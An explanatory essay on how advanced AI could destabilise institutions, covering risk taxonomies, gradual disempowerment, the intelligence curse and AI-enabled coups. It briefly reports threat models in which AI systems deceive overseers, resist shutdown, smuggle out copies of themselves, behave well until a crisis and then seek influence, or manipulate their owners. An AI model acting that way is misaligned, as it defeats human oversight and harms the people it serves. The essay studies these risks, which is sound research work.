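# Could advanced AI destabilise social institutions, and what would that imply for research choices?

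## What institutions are and when a risk counts as societal

Researchers in AI safety, law and economics have argued that advanced AI could damage the institutions through which people govern themselves, earn a living and find out what is true. Some care about courts, elections and labour markets for their own sake. Others think enough such damage could leave humanity permanently worse off, or extinct. The disagreement affects what a researcher should work on. Someone who expects the danger to come from one uncontrollable system has reason to do different work from someone who expects it to come from competition among companies that each behave sensibly.

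### Institutions and organisations

An institution, such as the law, is a lasting set of roles, rules and norms that governs a field of life. An organisation, such as a court, is a particular body that works within an institution. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economist Douglass North (1993) compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to the players. The rules include laws and constitutions, but also conventions and codes of conduct that people impose on themselves. The legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, similarly distinguish medicine, education and law from hospitals, schools and courts.

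Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, traced the term "institution" in social science back to 1725 and found no unanimity about its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Institutions* follows a common sociological usage that counts universities and business corporations as institutions.

Distinguishing institutions from organisations is useful because either can fail without the other. A newspaper can close while journalism carries on. Journalism could also be in serious trouble while every newspaper in a country stayed open, if reporters stopped checking facts before printing. Most data describe organisations and the people in them (cases filed, staff employed), but the most alarming claims are about institutions, so the data usually do not support those claims without further argument.

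### What it means to destabilise an institution

Change in an institution is not enough on its own to count as a societal risk. North described institutional change as constant and mostly incremental. Hartzog and Silbey cite the March of Dimes as a case of adaptation. The American charity set out to cure polio, then turned to birth defects and premature birth once the polio vaccine had succeeded.

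They describe institutions as depending on purpose, legitimacy, accountability and the ability to adapt, which suggests four things an institution could lose. It could lose its function, as when courts stop deciding cases in a reasonable time. It could lose legitimacy, as when judges go on ruling but the public no longer accepts the rulings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what makes up an institution from what keeps it in existence. In its example, judges make up the US Supreme Court, and citizens' acceptance of the court's authority maintains it. An institution loses accountability when nobody has to answer for a decision, perhaps because the judge, the clerk and the software supplier can each blame someone else. Finally, it can lose the ability to correct its errors, so that appeals, retractions or elections no longer catch mistakes. North wrote of societies that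 got "stuck" with beliefs and institutions that could not solve new problems.

These losses can occur separately. A court that let software draft its judgments might clear its backlog while losing accountability. Lost error correction is probably the hardest to observe, because the people and procedures that would have reported the problem have stopped working. Not every loss is bad, since some institutions deserve to be destabilised. In North's account, formal rules generally serve whoever had the bargaining power to write them.

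### Accident, misuse, misalignment and structure

In the late 2010s, writers on AI policy mostly divided the dangers into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a system unethically, for example by making a deepfake (a realistic synthetic video, image or recording) to disrupt politics. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division draws attention to the last step in a causal chain. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it.

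Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which may have contributed to the outbreak of the war, though historians still debate this. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A fatal Uber crash in 2018 looked like an accident but also had structural causes. Commentators first blamed the self-driving car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

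Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users want. It would count as an accident under the two-part scheme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Dafoe, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. An AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. If an AI gives confident answers that pass human checking but that it knows are wrong, it is misaligned. Ordinary testing works well against mistakes, but a misaligned system calls for the precautions a security team would take against an untrusted insider.

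Shah and colleagues also offer a usable test for structural risk. A harm is structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and if no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. They stress that their risk areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Remedies can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also useful to those who intend serious harm.

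The DeepMind paper then leaves structural risks out of its scope because they often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. This is reasonable for a technical plan, but if AI weakens institutions, it also weakens the usual remedy for structural harm. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the expert review *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still lists systemic risks, such as those to the labour market, alongside malicious use and malfunctions.

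### The phrase "societal-scale risk"

Zwetsloot and Dafoe supplied the idea of harm without a culprit, but not the phrase "societal-scale risk". The phrase reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The nonprofit's stated mission was already "to reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", as Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* reported. The Center's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The word "other" makes extinction one societal-scale risk among several. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They did not say how AI would cause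 extinction, as CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* pointed out at the time.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) defined the phrase seventeen days later. Its definition covers harms that occur on the scale of an entire society, and includes harms to individuals and groups when they are "sufficiently widespread". A draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already distinguished harm to individuals from harm to systems such as global supply chains. So a societal-scale risk is a risk of serious harm to a whole society or its main institutions, and not only to individuals. A software fault that skews verdicts in courts across a country would count, but one wrongly decided case would not. Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently widespread", and researchers dispute whether the label is useful.

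### A taxonomy based on accountability

Critch and Russell sort these harms by three considerations: whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and branch on yes-or-no questions until every case is covered. Critch and Russell start from AI having caused harm at a societal scale, then ask five questions about the technology's creators to divide the harms into six types.

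| Question about the creators | Answer and type | Example involving an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | No: type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Stock market: trading algorithms from many firms interact and cause a crash |
| Did they expect a major impact on society? | No: type 2, bigger than expected | Education: a popular advice bot leads groups of friends to drop out |
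| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No: type 3, worse than expected | Diplomacy: a mediation tool makes governments dependent on it |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | No: type 4, wilful indifference | Regulation: a company's harmful system survives an audit |
| Are they mainly state actors? | No: type 5, criminal weaponisation | Elections: criminals build a deepfake generator to disrupt a vote |
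| | Yes: type 6, state weaponisation | Policing: a government builds AI to repress its population |

Only the stock market example has happened as described. In the "flash crash" of 2010, algorithms from different companies took more than a trillion dollars off the value of US shares within minutes, and people then intervened and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell extend the pattern in a story about a "production web", in which companies that automate their management outcompete those that keep human managers. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because deals close faster. Eventually a group of firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply everything its members need. The group then faces no commercial pressure to look after people, who depend on it for basic needs.

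Critch and Russell's stories for types 2 to 4 are also fictional, but each describes a specific mechanism. The makers of the advice bot test it on individuals but never on groups of friends. Once more than half of people in their twenties use it, friends who all receive the suggestion to get some distance from their stressors take it far more seriously than any of them would alone. The mediation tool learns from user engagement, so it settles small disputes to the satisfaction of the staff involved while the agreements between their governments grow too complicated to handle without it. The audit fails because the auditors cannot understand the company's automated testing system, which no law requires to be intelligible.

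Critch and Russell concede that an exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful, since one could sort disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their taxonomy does draw attention to harm that no single actor causes, which work on a lone misaligned system tends to miss. But it has no separate type for misalignment, and a misaligned system could fall under any of the first four types. The questions also concern a system's creators, while users are responsible for much misuse. Critch and Russell give a delivery drone that criminals convert to carry explosives as an example of type 5, but its makers meant no harm, so the questions would put it under a different type.

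### When harm to institutions becomes existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its permanence separates it from most harm to institutions. The flash crash, for example, hit a central institution of the American economy but was over the same day, so it was far from an existential catastrophe.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to such a catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or makes recovery impossible. Institutions hardly matter to this argument. The system acquires resources and resists shutdown because both help with almost any goal, and people cannot stop it. In a thought experiment attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI whose only goal is to prove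 the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the task.

On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Synthetic media have made public argument nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has taught people to censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier world might have survived the same attack, but this one had already lost its capacity for self-correction. That loss is the point at which harm to institutions is supposed to turn into existential risk.

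One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that trouble can spread quickly, but it does little to show that recovery would be impossible, since economies did recover. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh responds by calling for monitoring and simulation, most of which has yet to be built. The scenario is a thought experiment and has no probability attached. Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential, and this version is easier to defend. In a related argument, about gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces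 them, without any triggering event.

### AI in December 2026 and the evidence available

Some premises of these scenarios are now true. The strongest AI models act as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Over a billion people use AI. Developers' methods for aligning and monitoring it are still imperfect.

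Whether institutions are suffering as a result is a separate question, and waiting for a clear answer is risky. People have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them, which Shah and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Several kinds of evidence are available. Formal models show whether a conclusion, such as a lasting loss of human influence, follows from stated assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. Experiments are the best way to establish cause and effect. A randomised trial can show that a conversation with a chatbot changed people's opinions, but it covers particular people and topics over a short period, and an election involves much more than that.

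Economic data cover whole countries and track jobs and income directly, but changes in them are hard to attribute to AI because interest rates, trade and much else affect the same figures. Records from elections, courts, peer review and chatbot use come from the institutions themselves, so they can prove that a harm has occurred. However, they seldom allow a comparison with what would have happened without AI, and they contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down. Surveys measure public belief, which is a large part of whether a court or a newspaper has kept its legitimacy. A survey of experts about catastrophe is weaker evidence, because it measures only what they expect, and they may be wrong.

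## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe ends in a sudden collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence without any collapse, and that the economy may grow throughout. In their account, companies, governments and audiences replace people with AI for ordinary reasons, one task at a time. The paper has no experiments or formal model, so its case depends on whether each step of the argument follows from the one before.

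### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and states roughly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They influence them explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
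3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence shrink, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

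The first five are premises. The sixth is the conclusion, but it also assumes that people who had lost this much influence could not win it back.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A company that needs staff has to pay them, and they spend their wages on what they want. Workers can strike. An official can refuse to carry out an order, or leak it to a newspaper. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a similar reason to look after its citizens. This influence depends on people doing the work, and needs no vote or law. If AI did the work instead, people would have to protect their interests through votes and purchases without it.

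### Losing influence over the economy

In the economic part of the argument, as in Critch and Russell's production web, the main force is competition, which pushes firms to automate even if their managers would rather keep their staff. The pressure is stronger because AI systems can be copied. A new engineer takes years to train, while a company can copy a trained AI system at once and pay only for the computers it runs on. The law also requires employers to give workers rest, safe conditions and often a minimum wage, but requires none of these for AI systems.

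People may also stop investing in human skills before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to spend five years learning it, and an agency has little reason to train that student. Human translators then become scarcer and less skilled, which gives the agency another reason to switch to AI. As AI takes over hiring, purchasing and investment too, people lose influence over what the economy produces, as well as their wages.

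People may begin to lose influence before work is fully automated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. If a human-AI team wins because it is faster, but its output reflects values that a human-only team would not have expressed, important work could drift away from human values while a person is still nominally doing it.

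Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a formal model of the competitive pressure. In the model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm an amount s in labour costs, and further automation gets harder at a rate k. Each laid-off worker also spends less, which costs the whole sector an amount ℓ in sales. The firm that laid the worker off bears only ℓ/N of that loss, because its rivals lose sales too. Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas firms that wanted to maximise their joint profits would stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The excess, as long as neither share reaches 0 or 100%, is

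ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Excess automation is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

Every firm in the model can foresee this outcome, but each still automates to this extent because that is its best choice whatever its rivals do. Voluntary agreements between firms fail for the same reason. A tax on each automated task changes the incentive, but a tax on capital income or a universal basic income (UBI, a regular payment to everyone) does not.

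The result supports the claim that competition can push owners into choices that harm both them and their workers. It gives less support to the claim that people could not stop the process, since an ordinary tax would correct it if a government were willing to impose one. The model assumes that the sector doesn't recover all the lost spending, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, although they may be richer than they are today. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer count on meeting their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is not obviously a catastrophe, since citizens of small countries have almost no influence over the world economy and many live very well. But those citizens have something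 to sell to the rest of the world, and people in this scenario might not.

### Losing influence over culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves as people copy some ideas and drop others. Until now, ideas have survived and spread only through people, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to lose those who would have spread it. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rejects much of the argument but calls this a great point. If AI did the work, a society could adopt beliefs that left its members sick, idle or childless and still prosper, so those beliefs could survive.

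AI can take over culture much as it takes over jobs. It makes text, music and video more cheaply than people can. It selects what each person sees, and for some people it takes the place of a teacher, friend or partner. Companies earn money from attention, so they have reason to let their systems find and exploit psychological weaknesses by trial and error. AI systems can also respond to one another's output, which lets ideas spread and change faster than people can judge them.

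Davidson replies that people would still be the audience. If they had most of the money, they would determine what sold. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit answered in the comments on the post that culture largely sets what consumers want, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. Kulveit's example was anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have very little money but influence right-wing American debate on Twitter.

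Davidson pointed out that people would own the AI systems making the content. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people already produce clickbait for money, and that shareholders in a clickbait company would compete to produce more of it. Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that if AI makes excellent content very cheap, a group with 1% of the resources might make material about as engaging as everyone else's, and people would then choose whatever appealed to them most.

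Human ownership of AI systems seems a weak protection against harmful cultural change. Newspapers and film studios are owned by humans, and the market still rewards them for things their audiences later regret. But bad culture is much less serious than a culture that leads people to give up control permanently, and neither side offers evidence on how much AI could influence a whole population. Experiments on persuasion give some idea of the effect of a single conversation.

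### How a loss in one system weakens the others

People usually use one system to correct another. Voters elect governments that regulate markets, journalists expose governments, and customers boycott companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all of these systems at once, leaving none strong enough to correct the others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it, and looser limits raise their profits. They can also fund films, advertising and research that make automation look natural. If people come to believe that leaving decisions to AI is good sense, they will vote and shop accordingly. In a reply to Davidson, a co-author called the spread of this belief the most worrying version of the argument, ahead of a failure to provide a universal basic income.

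Davidson pointed out that the systems start in reasonable condition, so their connections could just as well keep them that way. People who kept their wealth, for example, could use it to support media they trusted and politicians who protected them. The author replied that the feedback could easily run in the other direction. That is true, but it means the links between the systems don't determine whether they stay in good condition or decline. Something else has to start the decline, and in the paper as written it is mostly the loss of wages.

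### Christiano's earlier version

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a forerunner of the argument in 2019. *What failure looks like* begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that matter. It is easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them work out whether they should, because anyone can count votes and learn by trial and error which messages win them. Machine learning makes this trial and error far more powerful. Christiano expected people to respond by building better measures, which would then fail too. For example, police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them, and legislatures would produce convincing stories about problems they had not solved.

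Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". People would get richer for a while, and they might never all agree that things had gone wrong. In a second, more violent scenario, some AI systems would seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well while that was useful, then stop during a war or natural disaster, when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

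Christiano presented both scenarios as what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues go further. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarised their case as the claim that people could lose control even after solving alignment, when it introduced a discussion with co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Most of the dispute with Davidson is about this claim.

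### Whether income would still go to people

Davidson replies to the economic argument that people could lose their wages without losing their income. If machines do all the work and own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems might earn wages, but companies can copy them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, leaving the systems nothing to save. If they did earn more than that, governments could tax the earnings at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would lead anyone to let AI systems own property, since an investor who wants to compete can let AI manage a portfolio without giving up ownership of it.

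Kulveit responded that it is hard to own a share of everything in an economy that is changing very fast. Property and taxation also depend on a state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why this reliance would grow, since wages also depend on the state. A co-author answered that someone who loses their savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter replied that this legal barrier would restrict AI systems at least as much, so it would move wealth between groups of people rather than from people to AI.

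Work on taxation supports part of each side. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that capital's share of income would approach 100%, so people's incomes would depend on how much capital they own. A tax on capital could make incomes more equal. A tax on AI services would eventually raise almost nothing, because their share of output shrinks towards zero as other inputs, such as hardware, become the scarce ones. A UBI would last only if the government tied it to total capital income, and the owners of capital would have reason to lobby for slower increases. Davidson's plan to tax AI earnings could therefore work if the tax fell on capital rather than AI services, but a government would have to keep defending it against the richest people in the country.

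Davidson also suggests giving everyone a sum of money from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if a UBI is someone's only income, by contrast, the only way to get ahead is to persuade the government to pay their group more, so citizens become something like full-time activists. Duvenaud added that they might have to compete for sympathy with millions of virtual beings that the same resources could support and that could seem more deserving.

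Davidson is right that the end of wages does not mean the end of human income. But most people own little capital, and Davidson agrees that the same forces strongly tend to concentrate wealth. Christiano also anticipated a problem for people who do own capital. In *What failure looks like*, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

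### Whether everyone would lose influence

Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The figure comes from rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, not from a calculation, so the reasoning behind it is more useful. Davidson estimates that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the US and Chinese governments. If alignment were solved, they could ask truthful, extremely capable AI systems whether they were about to lose power. They would badly want to keep it, and there are few enough of them to make a deal with each other.

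Kulveit disputes that these people are in charge in the relevant sense. Large organisations have interests of their own, and the person at the top often serves those interests. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but monarchs, who once had a large say in how it was spent, now have almost none. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to be loyal to the institution they work for. Leaders would then approve decisions they did not really make. If the systems were instead loyal to the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist.

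The monarchy is a weaker example than it looks because, as another commenter pointed out, English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost the throne when he tried to rule against Parliament. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. By analogy, leaders would see the threat from AI and fight it, which resembles an open takeover more than a gradual one. Still, the monarchy shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

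Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit calls a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He says the argument does not require misalignment in that sense. Davidson replied that if AI met that standard, gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than AI that seeks power. A co-author added that researchers might find a way to align AI that makes systems slower or less capable. Competition could then keep companies from adopting it, and the world would have misaligned AI even though researchers knew how to avoid it.

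Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, about twenty companies develop leading AI systems and several blocs of countries compete. The systems do not seek power, but they spend most of the resources they control on things of no value to people. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing and avoid AI that would tell them the truth. Governments cannot make a deal because neither side's AI can verify the other's without inspecting its code and training data, which no country will allow. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still judged changes on that scale unlikely. The scenario also relies on misalignment, and the version without it was weaker.

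### Whether AI systems would have to act together

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). He called the paper one of the smarter arguments on the subject but asked when humans were ever in control. Small teams were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek cheaply, so Cowen expected many people to own AI and the systems to check one another. An individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but societies rarely do this except against serious criminals. Cowen saw no reason to think AI systems in China and America would collude against people, and thought a serious model of worldwide collusion would favour "checks and balances forever".

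However, none of the six claims requires collusion. The argument is that people lose influence because companies and countries compete, and AI systems that compete with one another still displace the people who used to do the work. Spreading AI among many owners could make this worse. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, two competing firms over-automate half as much as a very large number of firms would, all else equal. Cowen's question about control is a stronger objection. People have never steered history as a group, and plenty of governments have served their citizens badly. Kulveit and colleagues need only the weaker premise that people's needs have limited how badly things could go, but weakening the premise makes it harder to say how much people would lose.

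A natural remedy is to give everyone a personal AI that faithfully represents their interests. The authors doubt this would be enough, because many of the dangers are collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. One author gave the example of small states in an arms race, each with an excellent AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also try to gain an advantage by committing first, or refuse to share power for fear of a trick they could not foresee. The same author compared people to monkeys whose forest lies beside a city. Some monkeys have honest human lawyers and some own shares, but the city keeps growing, the rent on the forest rises, and eventually the monkeys have to sell.

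This author was not certain, and said the answer depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Davidson expects them to get easier. There would be few parties and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation more stable, and AI could help them reach agreements. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms fail to cooperate even with perfect foresight, so better advice alone would not help them. But those firms choose only once, and nobody can hold them to an agreement.

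Experiments with AI agents suggest that making them more capable does not by itself make them cooperate. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone equally. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated less in these games than other models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) examines three newer models in three kinds of social dilemma. When simulated users copied the agents that earned the most, large groups tended to get poor results for everyone. The simulation left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

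Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete over 500 rounds for a resource that only some of them could use at once. When fewer than about half could use it, populations of varied models that could adapt overloaded it more often than the simplest population. When there was plenty, they almost never overloaded it. The title is broader than this experiment supports, because the models were tiny by current standards and "sophistication" meant variety, learning and grouping more than intelligence. Johnson also set the simplest agents to try for the resource at exactly the rate that would fill it on average, which is hard to beat. However, Johnson cites a separate test in which larger commercial models did worse than small ones.

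These games mostly leave out the things people use to solve such problems, including contracts, courts and reputations. Some economists expect AI agents to make bargaining so cheap that parties can reach detailed agreements that would cost too much today, which they call a "Coasean singularity" after the economist Ronald Coase. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes ways for AI agents to write and carry out their own contracts, and includes a benchmark of whether they cooperate. This is closer than the games to the situation Davidson has in mind, but it leaves open who would enforce a contract between two governments.

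### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument assumes people will stand by as they lose influence. Jedlička points out that Kasirzadeh describes feedback that makes matters worse, as do Kulveit and colleagues, but that neither account includes feedback that would slow things down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. The professionals whose jobs are now at risk may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička also expects results to differ from place to place, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese state controls companies more tightly. A "global and permanent" loss of influence would have to occur despite all these differences.

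Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth, but his cases do not show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the argument is about a time when employers would no longer need them. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be badly aimed and that any state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Resistance therefore has the best chance while human labour is still valuable.

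### The premises that carry the conclusion

Davidson accepts that most people could lose a great deal of influence if their labour lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues need two further premises to conclude that humanity would be disempowered. The first is that owning capital or holding office would stop giving people real control, even if AI systems did what their developers wanted. The evidence for this consists of analogies, such as the king's revenue and the monkeys' forest. The second is that the people who still had influence could not cooperate to keep it or to restore it to everyone else. The model of layoffs and the experiments give this some support, but none of them resembles a negotiation between a few powerful governments with capable advisers.

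The kind of danger depends most on the premise about ownership and office. If that premise is false, a small number of people, rather than machines, end up in control, and they no longer need everyone else.

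## The argument that power could pass to a few people

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and needs most of the population to obey the law without constant policing. If AI could do the work of these people, whoever controlled the AI would have less reason to consider anyone else's interests. Control over government or the economy might then pass to a small group, which is called power concentration. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

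In its profile of extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours describes several ways power could pass to a few people. A small group could seize it deliberately. Some people could become so rich that governments start to serve them, or that their part of the economy outgrows everyone else's. Ordinary people could also lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together. People who worry about this disagree about which of these matters most, and about whether "a few" means one person or several thousand.

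### What rulers need from the public

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) has a chapter on how states depend on their citizens. For example, a government funded by taxes collects more when its citizens are productive, so it has reason to educate them and protect their property. The paper cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that the need for taxes and soldiers pushed states towards more responsive institutions. It also cites South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

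Governments also need people to use force on their behalf. Soldiers and police officers have families among the population, which limits what a government can do to the public. They can refuse an order, or stand aside while somebody else overthrows the government. Civil servants can resist less visibly, by choosing how strictly to apply a rule. No state has enough inspectors to check everyone, so tax collection and public order depend mainly on voluntary compliance.

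AI could weaken each kind of dependence. If it did most of the work in the economy, tax revenue would come mainly from the profits of AI. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could do much of the work of soldiers and police, and might let a government stop a protest before it grew. AI administrators would apply rules as written, with no convictions of their own. Cheap monitoring would make voluntary compliance less important. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, so many of them would be popular.

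Governments would probably stop needing different groups of people at different times. Software can process a tax return long before machines can police a city, so a government that had automated its offices would still depend on its army. The army is also the hardest to do without, because a ruler who has lost the soldiers' support usually can't stay in office, even if the clerks remain loyal.

### The intelligence curse

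Power could pass to a few people without anybody planning it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states, companies and large bureaucracies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and they affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt. A government that wants more revenue therefore builds schools and roads, and a company that badly needs programmers offers them shares and free meals.

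If AI did the work, governments would no longer have a financial reason to educate workers. A common reply is that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Drago and Laine answer that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but someone still has to fund the school. The government would have no financial reason to do so, and parents without wages couldn't afford to.

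States would instead get their revenue from taxes on AI companies and the businesses that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for national budgets that become more like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's. They doubt that governments would share the money out, because a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a universal basic income might fall behind its rivals.

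Drago and Laine expect people to keep running the powerful organisations, at least for a while, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment expects leaders to lose real control as well.

The argument about money is more convincing than the argument about votes. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote in large numbers. A whole population without jobs could vote for the same treatment. But pensioners' votes count only because officials carry out election results and soldiers do not stop them. If a few people commanded the AI systems that had replaced those officials and soldiers, a majority would have no way to enforce its decision. Whether the drift ends with a few people holding power therefore depends on who controls the AI that does the work of officials and soldiers.

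### Seizing power deliberately

Control of that AI is also the central issue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile). The paper argues that a coup needs accomplices, but that a group with enough capable AI could do without most of them. Any officer or official the plotters approach might refuse or expose them, and the plotters would still need people to run the country afterwards.

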